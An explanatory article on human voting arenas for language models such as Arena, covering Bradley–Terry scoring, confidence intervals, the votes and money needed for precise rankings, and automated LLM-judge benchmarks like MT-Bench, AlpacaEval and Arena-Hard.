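# Human voting arenas for language models and the automated scores that stand in for them

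## How a voting arena turns votes into scores

A voting arena is a website where people send their own prompts to two anonymous language models, read both answers and pick the better one. The operators combine these votes to rank the models. The largest such site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text ranking covered 427 models and included 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

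Arenas exist because much of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. A multiple-choice test can measure knowledge of chemistry but not which of two cover letters is better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who describe the site's method in *Chatbot Arena*, added that fixed tests lose their value once their questions end up in training data. They asked voters to compare answers rather than grade them because a crowd of strangers is unlikely to share one grading standard.

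Votes are slow to gather. A precise ranking takes tens of thousands of them per model, and new models appear every few weeks. Developers and researchers therefore often use a proxy, an automated substitute for votes. One kind is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers. Another is a reward model, which is trained on past votes to give each answer a number that predicts preference. Both are used to estimate the voted score, which itself comes from a statistical model and depends on several choices made in building that model.

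### From student project to company

Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under a research group called LMSYS. The first votes came in on 24 April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), published on 3 May, included a leaderboard based on one week of voting. Vicuna-13B, a chat model that LMSYS had made from Meta's LLaMA, was first with 1169 points. In November 2026 it was in 393rd place.

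The site had about 130,000 votes by December 2023 and more than three million by April 2025. The project became a company that spring and renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026. By the end of June 2026, Arena (2026) reported over 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes across the whole platform, which now also ranks models that make images, video and websites. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

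### One battle, from prompt to vote

A battle is one prompt and two models' answers to it, which a visitor judges. The visitor types the prompt, since the site supplies none, and the answers appear side by side. The visitor can vote at once or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. Visitors can vote that the first answer is better, that the second is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It then draws two new models for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

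Anonymity keeps people from voting for a brand. To protect it, according to the site's *FAQ*, Arena does not count votes cast after the models' names appear or votes from its side-by-side mode, where users choose the two models themselves.

Arena also discards some votes before computing scores, using filters listed in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena limits the number of battles it keeps for the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. It drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity ("What is your name?"), which account for less than 4%. Since September 2025, it has also removed voters whose choices look arbitrary by a statistical test.

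On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a second source. It had been turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. In these battles, users pick one answer or skip. Arena found that they favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had handled the conversation so far. It added a term for each bias to the calculation so that neither would affect the scores.

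### From votes to strengths

A plain win rate would make a poor ranking, because a model that had met mostly weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single positive strength, *s*, and sets the chance that A beats B at

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A model with twice the strength of its opponent should win two times in three. Strengths of this kind are awkward to read, so the site converts them to a chess-like scale, on which the Arena score is 1000 + 400 × log10(*s*). Put the scores back into the formula, write *d* for A's lead over B, and the chance that A wins becomes

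p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

*Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces the site's own code, which contains the constants. The rescaling is "purely cosmetic", as Arena says, since only the difference between two scores has meaning. Adding 50 points to every model's score would not change any prediction.

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(100/400) is about 1.78, so the odds are 1.78 to 1 and the stronger model should win 64% of the time. A lead of 10 points gives 51.4%, and a lead of 5 points 50.7%. Most of the gaps that make news are this small. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1527 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520, a 7-point gap that gives the leader a predicted win rate of 51.0%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, in fifteenth place, was 34 points behind the leader, and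 voters should still prefer it to the leader about 45% of the time.

The software estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. The strengths can also be used to predict results for pairs that never met. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, then A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100. A therefore leads C by 200 points and would be expected to win 76% of the time.

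Real votes may not match the formula's predictions. Suppose A and C do meet and A wins only 60% of those battles. No set of three scores can reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores can only approximate them. Chiang and colleagues treat the Bradley–Terry scores as the best one-number summary of the votes, and they compute the margins of error with a method that stays valid in large samples even when the formula is only approximately true.

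The formula handles only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a "64% win rate" includes half the ties. A vote for "both are bad" also names no winner, so it can only be counted as the same even split, and the voter's low opinion of both answers is lost.

Counting ties narrows the gaps between scores because ties pull every matchup towards an even result. In mid-November 2026, the leader of Arena's text table had 1526 points, 25 more than the model in eighth place. Arena also computes a version without ties, which leaves out about a quarter of the votes. In that version, the leader had 1550 points and was 31 ahead of eighth place.

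### Why the site gave up Elo

Until December 2023 the site used the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Elo rests on the same win-probability formula but updates the scores one game at a time:

new score = old score + K × (result − predicted result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a score. The order of games affects the final scores. Suppose two models both start at 1000, with K at 32. A wins the first game and rises to 1016, while B falls to 984. B wins the second game and gains more than 16 points because it had the lower score. B ends at about 1001.5 and A at about 998.5, so B is ahead because it won last, even though each model has won once.

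Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a language model with fixed weights does neither. Choosing K is also a matter of judgment, and the choice can change the ranking. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) discusses this weakness.

LMSYS first tried to stabilize the scores by shuffling the vote history into 1,000 different orders and combining the results. This worked, but the margins of error were too wide. Because LMSYS had the complete record of every battle, it could fit all the votes at once instead of updating the scores after each battle. Switching to this method hardly changed the ranking but gave a better measure of how uncertain each score was. Despite the change, LMArena was still telling visitors in January 2026 that it used Elo.

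A drawback of the new method is that it assumes a model never changes. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version scored 1152, a gap that predicts the older version would win 57% of the time. LMSYS was not sure the older version was better, because the voters or prompts might have changed in the meantime, or the retired version might have benefited from never facing the newest models. It put the March version back into the arena, where it was still performing well after 1,000 new votes. Providers can also change a hosted model without notice, in which case a single score combines the results of two different systems.

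### Pairs that meet unequally often

Some pairs of models meet far more often than others, partly because new models have had little time to collect battles and retired models are no longer entered in them. Chiang and colleagues also favored pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most.

The Bradley–Terry formula is only an approximation, so a model's score depends somewhat on which opponents it faced. If the formula held exactly, uneven matchups would not bias the scores, because a win over a weak opponent would raise a model's score less than a win over a strong one. Weighting each battle by the inverse of how often its pair meets corrects for this bias. If one pair has met 2,000 times and another 200 times, each vote on the rarer pair counts ten times as much. The fit then estimates the scores the models would have had if every pair had met equally often.

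Arena introduced an improved version of this weighting on 23 July 2025 and reported wider margins of error as a result, because giving a few votes heavy weight also amplifies their noise. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that the scores remain unbiased however the company sets the sampling rates. That is right for bias from the choice of opponents, but reweighting pairs doesn't correct for who comes to the site to vote or what they ask.

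### Confidence intervals and ranks

A confidence interval is the range of scores compatible with the votes at a stated level, usually 95%. Arena used to compute it by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the votes at random many times, refitting the scores each time and measuring how far they scatter. Since July 2025 it has used a direct formula, which gave nearly identical intervals with a fraction of the computation. In sample output that LMArena published with its ranking software, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1124.1 and a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is about 6.5, so the 95% interval runs from 1117.6 to 1130.5.

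Intervals decide how much of the ranking deserves belief. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues described in 2024, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own. Models with overlapping intervals could therefore share a rank. Arena replaced this rule on 14 November 2025. Every model now has a unique raw rank, which is simply its place in the order of scores, and next to it a rank spread. The best rank in the spread follows the old rule. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit lies above the model's own lower limit. The top of the text table in mid-November 2026 shows how this works out:

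| Raw rank | Model | Score | Interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 | 1516–1536 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 | 1517–1527 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 | 1505–1517 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 1501–1513 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

No model's interval lies entirely above Gemini 4 Carbon's, so its best rank is 1. Two other models have upper limits above 1516, so its worst rank is 3. Under the old rule, the first three models would have shared first place, and Claude Opus 5.5 would have shared third with the four models below it.

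Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a rough test of whether the models differ, and it can err in both directions. The intervals for Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder just touch, at 1517, and their rank spreads overlap. But their scores differ by 11 points, and if their errors are independent, the margin on that difference is about 8 points (the square root of 5² + 6²), so a direct comparison would separate them. Arena also writes that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is an even looser test. Read literally, this rule makes Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 tied because both rank spreads include rank 3, even though their intervals do not overlap.

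On 18 December 2025 LMArena released *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package used for all its leaderboards. Outsiders can use it to check the Bradley–Terry fit, the reweighting and the direct formula for intervals, but they cannot recompute the full ranking because the company publishes only a fraction of its votes. The package computes each model's 95% interval separately, so with 427 models on the list, about 21 true scores should fall outside their intervals by chance alone.

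These intervals cover only sampling noise, the chance variation in which votes came in. A bias shared by every voter would not widen them. Arena adjusts its scores for one such influence, the style of an answer. The intervals also wouldn't account for an advantage that a company gained by privately testing many versions of a model before release, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes.

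## How many votes a ranking needs, and what they cost in time and money

The margin of error on an Arena score shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. A few thousand votes will place a new model to within about 10 points. Telling it apart from models with similar scores can take months, and by then its developer may well have released a newer model.

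### From votes to margins of error

If a model meets only opponents of exactly its own strength and never ties, each vote is a coin toss, worth 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After *n* votes, the model's win rate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.5/√*n*. With 2,500 votes this is 0.01, or one percentage point.

To turn this into Arena points, divide by the slope of the curve that links score to win rate. The slope is p(1 − p) × ln(10)/400, which for an even match is 0.25 × 2.303/400, or 0.00144 per point. One percentage point of win rate is therefore worth about 7 Arena points, and the standard error of the score is 347/√*n*. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side:

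95% margin = 681/√*n* points.

A margin of ±10 points takes about 4,600 votes, ±5 takes 18,500 and ±2.5 takes 74,000.

In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) reached matching figures for a much smaller arena, where visitors picked the more formulaic of two texts. They put the standard error near 27 points at 162 games per model, and 347/√162 is 27.3. They also estimated that 4,500 comparisons spread evenly over their 18 models would reduce the error to 16 points, and 18,000 would reduce it to 8. Each comparison counts as a game for both models, so 4,500 comparisons give each model 500 games.

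Roongta and colleagues' own ratings were too noisy to rank the models. They simulated 18 equally good models, and 15 of the 18 real ratings fell within the range that chance alone would produce 90% of the time. More votes would not have fixed this, because the site used Elo with a fixed K, which keeps ratings fluctuating indefinitely. They recommend switching to a Bradley–Terry fit, as LMSYS did.

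### How the formula compares with published margins

Real votes differ from coin tosses in ways that both widen and narrow the margin. Ties narrow it because a tie counts as half a win, which is the expected result between equal models and so adds no scatter. About a quarter of Arena's text votes are ties, which lowers the 681 in the formula to 590.

Unequal opponents widen the margin of error, because a predictable result carries less information. A vote against an opponent 200 points weaker provides 73% as much information as a vote against an equal, and a vote against one 400 points weaker provides 33%. The formula also treats the opponents' scores as known, although they have margins of error too.

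IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on Arena's rankings, includes the vote count and margin for each model it lists. These rows come from its reports on the weeks ending 12 July, 6 September and 22 November 2026:

| Model | Week ending | Votes | Published margin | 681/√*n* | 590/√*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 July | 1,740 | ±14 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 September | 2,906 | ±11 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
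| Gemini 4 Neon | 22 November | 5,555 | ±9 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 September | 27,189 | ±5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 6 September | 72,099 | ±4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 22 November | 84,188 | ±3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The version that allows for ties is almost exact for models with few votes, but it underestimates the margin for models with many. For a model with 72,099 votes, it gives a margin of about 2 points, while Arena published 4. An extra error of about 3 points that does not shrink as the model gets more votes would explain most of the difference. Uncertainty in the opponents' scores is a likely source, and Arena's reweighting of pairs and adjustment for style probably add noise.

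The simple formula estimates the number of votes needed fairly well for margins down to about ±5. For smaller margins, it gives only a lower bound. Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 12,000 votes between September and November, more than many models on the list have in total, but its rounded margin fell by only one point.

### Telling two close models apart

A ranking depends on differences between scores, and each score has an error. If two models each have *n* votes against the other models, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 × 347/√*n*, or 491/√*n*.

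A test also needs power, which is the chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 95% level, the true gap must be 2.80 standard errors wide (1.96 for the level plus 0.84 for the power). The votes needed for each model are then

*n* = (1,377/gap)².

Detecting a 50-point gap takes about 760 votes per model. A 20-point gap takes 4,700, a 10-point gap 19,000, and a 5-point gap about 76,000, or 57,000 if a quarter of the votes are ties. With a 5-point lead, voters prefer the stronger model 50.7% of the time, so most of these votes go toward detecting a difference that an individual user would not notice.

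Many of the top-ranked models are closer together than that. IT之家's table for 22 November shows the models in seventh to tenth place within 2 points of one another. Separating two models 2 points apart would take about 470,000 votes each, more than five times as many as any model in that table has. Separating the top two, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which are 7 points apart, would take about 39,000 votes each, but Argon had 27,193 and Carbon 4,262.

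Settling a 5-point gap would take about 38,000 direct battles between the two models, or about 152,000 battles if each model is compared with the whole field separately. But because real votes do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, a model can win the direct contest and still do slightly worse against the other models.

A strict ranking of all the models is harder still because, as LMSYS pointed out, the confidence intervals must all hold at once, rather than each holding 95% of the time. With 427 models, a standard correction for multiple comparisons raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to about 3.85. Keeping the margins as narrow as before would then take nearly four times as many votes.

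### What better pairing saves

An arena can try to save votes by choosing which models to compare. LMSYS designed a rule that draws each pair of models with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval on that pair's win rate. The rule strongly favours pairs that have rarely been compared. If two pairs have equally variable results, a pair compared 100 times is eight times as likely to be drawn next as one compared 400 times.

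To test the rule, LMSYS fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 recorded votes and then simulated new votes from those scores. It compared how many votes the rule and plain random pairing needed to reach the same precision:

| What the votes estimate | Random pairing | Adaptive pairing | Extra votes for random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of every pair | 6,800 | 4,400 | 54% |
| Score of every model | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

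The large saving is in estimating how often each model beats each other model, which the leaderboard does not show. Only battles between A and B can measure how often A beats B, and 50 models form 1,225 pairs, so it helps to send votes to the pairs that have few. But there are only 50 scores to estimate, and every battle a model takes part in improves the estimate of its score. The choice of opponent matters much less, provided that the two models are not badly mismatched.

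The score test also stopped at a coarse target, an interval 0.3 wide on the natural-log scale, or about 52 Arena points from end to end. The simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the test could not show how well adaptive pairing works when real votes depart from it.

An arena can more effectively decide which models get the votes. The 30 April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave increased sampling of new and leading models as an example of how it adjusts otherwise uniform odds. The policy that followed keeps the adjustments but drops the example. Extra battles get a new model its votes sooner, but they draw on the same pool of voters, so other models get theirs later. Unreleased models also draw on that pool. The policy guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between publicly available models only, so up to 80%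 can include an unreleased one.

### Why separate leaderboards multiply the need

People who choose a model for one purpose want a ranking for that purpose, and only some of the votes are relevant to it. If a share *q* of the votes falls into a category, reaching a given margin of error in that category takes 1/*q* times as many votes overall.

Language is the most extreme case. In the data that LMSYS published in 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% were in Chinese. Every other language, including Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese, had less than 2%. A margin of ±5 takes 18,500 votes per model in the language being ranked. If that language had a 2% share, each model would need about 930,000 votes in total, and even a margin of ±10 would take 230,000.

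Coding gets a larger share of the votes, but its ranking is still noticeably less precise than the overall one. On 6 September 2026, the coding table in IT之家 had 25% to 30% as many votes per model as the overall text table. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a margin of ±9 overall and ±16 for coding, and Muse Spark 1.2 had ±10 overall and ±20 for coding. A model that receives votes at a quarter of the rate takes four times as long to reach the same precision.

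With margins of this size, rankings can change even when the models do not. According to IT之家, in the week ending 12 July Claude Fable 5 lost 17 points on the coding table and dropped from first place to fifth, but gained 31 points in mathematics and rose from second to first. Its coding score was based on 2,036 votes and had a margin of ±14.

Text categories can share votes, since a French question about Python counts towards both French and coding, but a ranking of image generators or website builders needs its own votes. Claude Fable 5.2 entered the website-building table in mid-November with a score of 1838 ± 21, based on 1,215 votes. A week later it had 2,042 votes and a score of 1824.

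Wide margins of error matter less on that table because the models are further apart. On 22 November second place was 47 points ahead of third, a gap that would take about 860 votes per model to detect, according to the formula. The number of votes a ranking needs depends as much on how close the models are as on the margin of error wanted.

### From votes to days

In early 2024 LMSYS was collecting 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day for more than 50 models, with spikes when a new model or a new ranking appeared. Each vote counts for two models, so an even split would have given each of 50 models 40 to 80 votes a day. At that pace, reaching a margin of ±10 took two to four months.

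The site is much busier now. The software catalogue AI Directory put Arena's total at more than 5.3 million votes in February 2026, and the text ranking had 9.2 million on 22 November. If both figures describe the text ranking, it gained roughly 14,000 votes a day between those dates.

The count for a single model matters more, and two consecutive weekly tables make it possible to calculate. Between 15 and 22 November, Gemini 4 Argon went from 20,779 votes in IT之家's earlier table to 27,193, a gain of 916 a day. Muse Wonder gained 495 a day, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 356 and Claude Fable 5.1 gained 271. Across the eight models that appear in both tables and were still gaining votes, the median was about 430 a day. At these rates, the simple formula gives the following waits:

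| Goal | Votes per model | Days at 270 a day | Days at 430 a day | Days at 920 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of ±10 | 4,600 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Margin of ±5 | 18,500 | 69 | 43 | 20 |
| Margin of ±2.5 | 74,000 | 274 | 172 | 80 |
| Detect a 5-point gap (80% power) | 76,000 | 281 | 177 | 83 |

Some models had stopped gaining votes. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader, fell from 4,273 votes to 4,262 during that week, and Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 also lost a few. Arena was presumably entering them in few or no new battles while its filters removed some old votes. Without new battles, Carbon's margin of ±10 will not narrow.

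A model can appear on the leaderboard long before its score is precise. Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilized, defined as at least 1,000 votes and typically more. At 1,000 votes, the formula gives a margin of about ±22, or ±19 with ties. For models it had tested before release, Arena used to wait for 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Models that joined the text ranking in autumn 2026 generally had more than the minimum.

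New models are listed between a few days and about two weeks after release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It was not among the top models in the text table on 15 November, but a week later it was seventh, with 5,216 votes and a margin of ±9. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and by 22 November it was third with 5,555 votes. Some of those votes may date from private testing, since collecting them all after the release would have taken more than 1,000 a day. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and marks the resulting scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

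Reaching a precise score takes much longer. Claude Fable 5 had 7,252 votes and a margin of ±8 on 12 July. It gained 356 votes a day over the next eight weeks, which brought it to 27,189 votes and a margin of ±5. Claude Fable 5.1 joined the table in the week ending 6 September with a margin of ±11 and was at ±5 by 15 November. Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in the same week and gained votes three times as fast. By mid-November it had 62,675 votes and a margin of ±4.

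A model's rank can change even when its score is stable. Between 6 September and 22 November, Claude Fable 5.1's score went from 1504 to 1503, but its rank fell from third to ninth, mainly because newer models had entered above it. Anthropic had also released its successor by then.

Google released models even faster. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. A model that gains 430 votes a day collects about 21,000 in that time, just enough for a margin of ±5. A developer releasing models at this pace has to decide which one to build on long before there are enough votes to tell them apart. This is a strong reason to use a proxy such as AutoEval, which is built on reward models and can produce a ranking in about an hour. While a developer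 waits for more votes, the old ones also go out of date as voters' tastes change.

### What a four-day arena produced

New arenas start with no audience, and *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what is possible with a small one. The researchers had ten AI agents each train a language model from the same starting point. To learn which of the resulting models people preferred, they ran a voting site for four days, online and at COLM 2026, a conference on language models in San Francisco. Visitors compared the ten models and, from the third day, a version that the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained itself.

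Visitors cast 1,685 votes in ordinary battles. Huang and colleagues dropped 394 of them, mostly because the voter had not had time to read both answers or the vote was otherwise noisy. In the remaining 1,291, voters picked a winner 1,003 times, declared a tie 159 times and judged both answers bad 129 times. Attendance was uneven, with 701 of the accepted votes cast on a single day.

The ratings used even fewer votes. The team left out 496 accepted battles in which the models could search the web, because answers built on search results differ in style from ordinary ones. That left 795 votes for 11 models, an average of about 145 per model. For 145 votes, the formula predicts a margin of ±57, or ±50 with the observed share of ties. Most of the published margins were between ±42 and ±57. The margin for NVIDIA's model, which joined late, was ±105.

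The votes were enough to tell the best model from the worst. The model trained by GPT-6 Astra scored 1,095, with an interval from 1,040 to 1,154, and the one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 887, with an interval from 815 to 952. The six models in between scored from 981 to 1,038, and their intervals overlapped, so their order is uncertain.

A second arena, for improved versions of the same models, ran for two days. The order at the top was still unclear when it closed, so the team ran an extra round of a few hours with only three models. Including that round, the second arena collected 1,444 votes, of which 1,319 passed the checks and 1,096 entered the ratings. The extra round supplied 121 of the accepted votes. In that round, NVIDIA's model won 39 of its 65 battles against the Astra-trained model and lost 18, which corresponds to a lead of more than 100 points.

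Sixty-five battles were enough because the gap was so large and every battle was between these two models. Detecting a 5-point gap in the same way would take almost 600 times as many. The result also depends on what the score is meant to measure. When Huang and colleagues adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, the two models' overall ratings were level.

The whole study came to about $47,000 at cloud prices, including the training and the automated tests. The budget has no separate figure for the arena, so the cost per vote can't be worked out from it.

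### Who pays for the votes

Arena does not pay its voters, but it gives them free use of models that would otherwise cost money. When it was a university project, it relied on sponsors, including the data-science site Kaggle, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Together AI. The company now pays for the answers itself, with standard enterprise discounts, according to Summify's machine-written summary of an interview with its chief executive. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, also says Arena pays for access to other companies' models and for the computing behind its chats, images and videos.

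The size of that bill is not public, but list prices allow a rough estimate. In the 2024 data, an average prompt had 95 tokens (pieces of words), an average answer had 269, and a conversation had 1.3 turns. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those lengths and prices, a battle between two such models costs about 4 cents. The 18,500 votes needed for a margin of ±5 cost about $700.

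The true cost is probably several times higher. Current models often write longer answers, and developers usually charge for the hidden reasoning that comes before an answer. If the models generated ten times as many tokens, the bill would be close to $7,000. Most conversations also end without a vote. By June 2026, Arena had recorded more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about 8.5 conversations per vote.

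Investors covered the early costs, putting in $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. AI developers have since become the main source of income. In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that uses votes from Arena's users to test models for developers and other companies. By June 2026 its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, up from about $30 million in December.

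Customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena's income rises and falls with how much testing developers do. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the chief executive acknowledges this income is not recurring. Arena also ranks the companies that pay it. Sacra counts this among the main risks to the business, since the service would lose its value if customers believed that a high rank was for sale.

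Design Arena, a competitor with a similar business model, is free for visitors and sells private evaluations and preference data to AI developers. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates the company's revenue at $60 million a year as of July 2026, twelve months after the site opened with eight models and about 3,000 users.

Developers can also hire people to judge answers. The recruitment company Mercor charges them $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. When LMSYS asked graduate students to compare pairs of answers and check the facts, each comparison took three to five minutes. These figures imply a cost of $3 to $17 per comparison. The 4,600 comparisons needed for a margin of ±10 would cost between $14,000 and $77,000, and the 18,500 needed for ±5 between $56,000 and $310,000. An LLM judge has produced 60,000 verdicts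 for $157.

However, paid experts and arena visitors are not interchangeable. The experts in the LMSYS test looked up facts that ordinary voters missed, and they judged other people's questions instead of their own. A panel of specialists may judge medical accuracy better, but it would not reproduce a general audience's vote.

No one has published the cost of one arena vote. Arena discloses its revenue and its numbers of conversations and votes, but not its spending on computation, the discounts it receives or how many votes its paying customers use. The $100 million figure is a yearly rate for private testing, while the 82 million votes are a total for the whole platform since 2023, so dividing one by the other would be misleading. None of these accounts includes the voters' time, which would be the largest expense if Arena had to buy it at Mercor's rates.

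## Language models as judges on fixed prompts

A language model can replace an arena's visitors as the judge. Developers fix a list of prompts, collect the models' answers and have the judge compare them in pairs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that LMSYS built from its visitors' prompts, 1,000 verdicts on a new model cost about $20 in 2024. In November 2026, a model in Arena's text ranking took one to four days to receive 1,000 votes.

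### One run, step by step

A run starts with a fixed list of prompts, from 80 to about 800 in the best-known benchmarks. Each model answers every prompt once. The operator keeps the answers, so adding a model later requires new answers only from that model.

For each prompt, the operator sends the judge a single text that contains instructions, the prompt and two answers labelled A and B. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical set of instructions. The judge must be impartial, weigh helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and briefly explain its comparison before giving a verdict of A, B or tie. It must also ignore the order and length of the answers and, if both are equally good, choose the shorter one. The verdict has a fixed format so that a program can read it.

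LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, from April 2024, describes a more demanding version. The Arena-Hard judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then chooses among five verdicts, from A being much better to B being much better, so that a large loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one.

Judges often favour an answer because of its position. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested this by showing judges pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude v1 in 24%. Claude v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. The test was deliberately hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.

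The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times, and a tie otherwise. LMSYS kept both verdicts, so a judge that picks the first answer twice gives each model one win. Another method is to ask only once, in random order, and rely on position effects to average out over many prompts. These methods correct only for position, so a judge biased toward long answers will choose the longer one in either order.

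The last step turns the verdicts into a score. If a model wins 420 of 1,000 comparisons with one fixed opponent, its win rate is 42%, which corresponds to 56 points below that opponent on Arena's scale. LMSYS fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, as it did with votes. But when every battle involves the same opponent, the fit depends only on each model's record against that opponent, so it ranks the models in the same order as their win rates.

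LMSYS computed confidence intervals by bootstrapping, as it did for votes. The judge itself adds little noise. When LMSYS judged GPT-3.5 Turbo three times, the win rates were 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%.

### From all pairs to a single anchor

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, has 80 questions that they wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The researchers also used the questions to compare GPT-4's verdicts with human ones, and found that the two agreed about as often as people agreed with one another.

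Comparing every model with every other requires many more verdicts as the number of models grows. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and judging each pair on 80 questions, with the answers shown in both orders, takes 30,400 verdicts. Adding a twenty-first model takes another 3,200.

Zheng and colleagues therefore also had the judge grade answers one at a time, so the number of judgments grows in proportion to the number of models. They warned that these grades can fail to show small differences between two models and may shift when the judge model changes. For maths and reasoning questions, they could add a reference solution to the judge's instructions. In a test on ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without the solution and in 3 of 20 with it.

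AlpacaEval still compares two answers, but it gives every model the same opponent, called the anchor model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that used GPT-4 Turbo as both anchor and judge. The benchmark has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people asked a public demo of an earlier chat model. For each instruction, the judge sees the two answers in random order and gives the probability that it prefers the new model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and by construction it is 50% for the anchor against itself.

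With an anchor, adding a model takes 805 verdicts however many models are already on the list, and the earlier scores stay the same. AlpacaEval had more than 120 models by spring 2024. Judging 120 models against one anchor takes about 97,000 verdicts, compared with 5.7 million for judging every pair. One run cost about $10. AlpacaEval's main weakness was that models could raise their scores by writing longer answers, and Dubois and colleagues added a correction for this.

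### Prompts from arena traffic

Arena-Hard, unlike MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, takes its prompts from arena voters. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into the arena. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, then used a clustering program to sort the rest into about 4,000 topics.

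GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. More than 500 topics remained, and they drew 500 prompts, two from each of 250 topics.

The scoring cost about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo, or $45 with the open model Llama 3 70B. GPQA, a science test of about the same size that experts wrote by hand, cost over $120,000.

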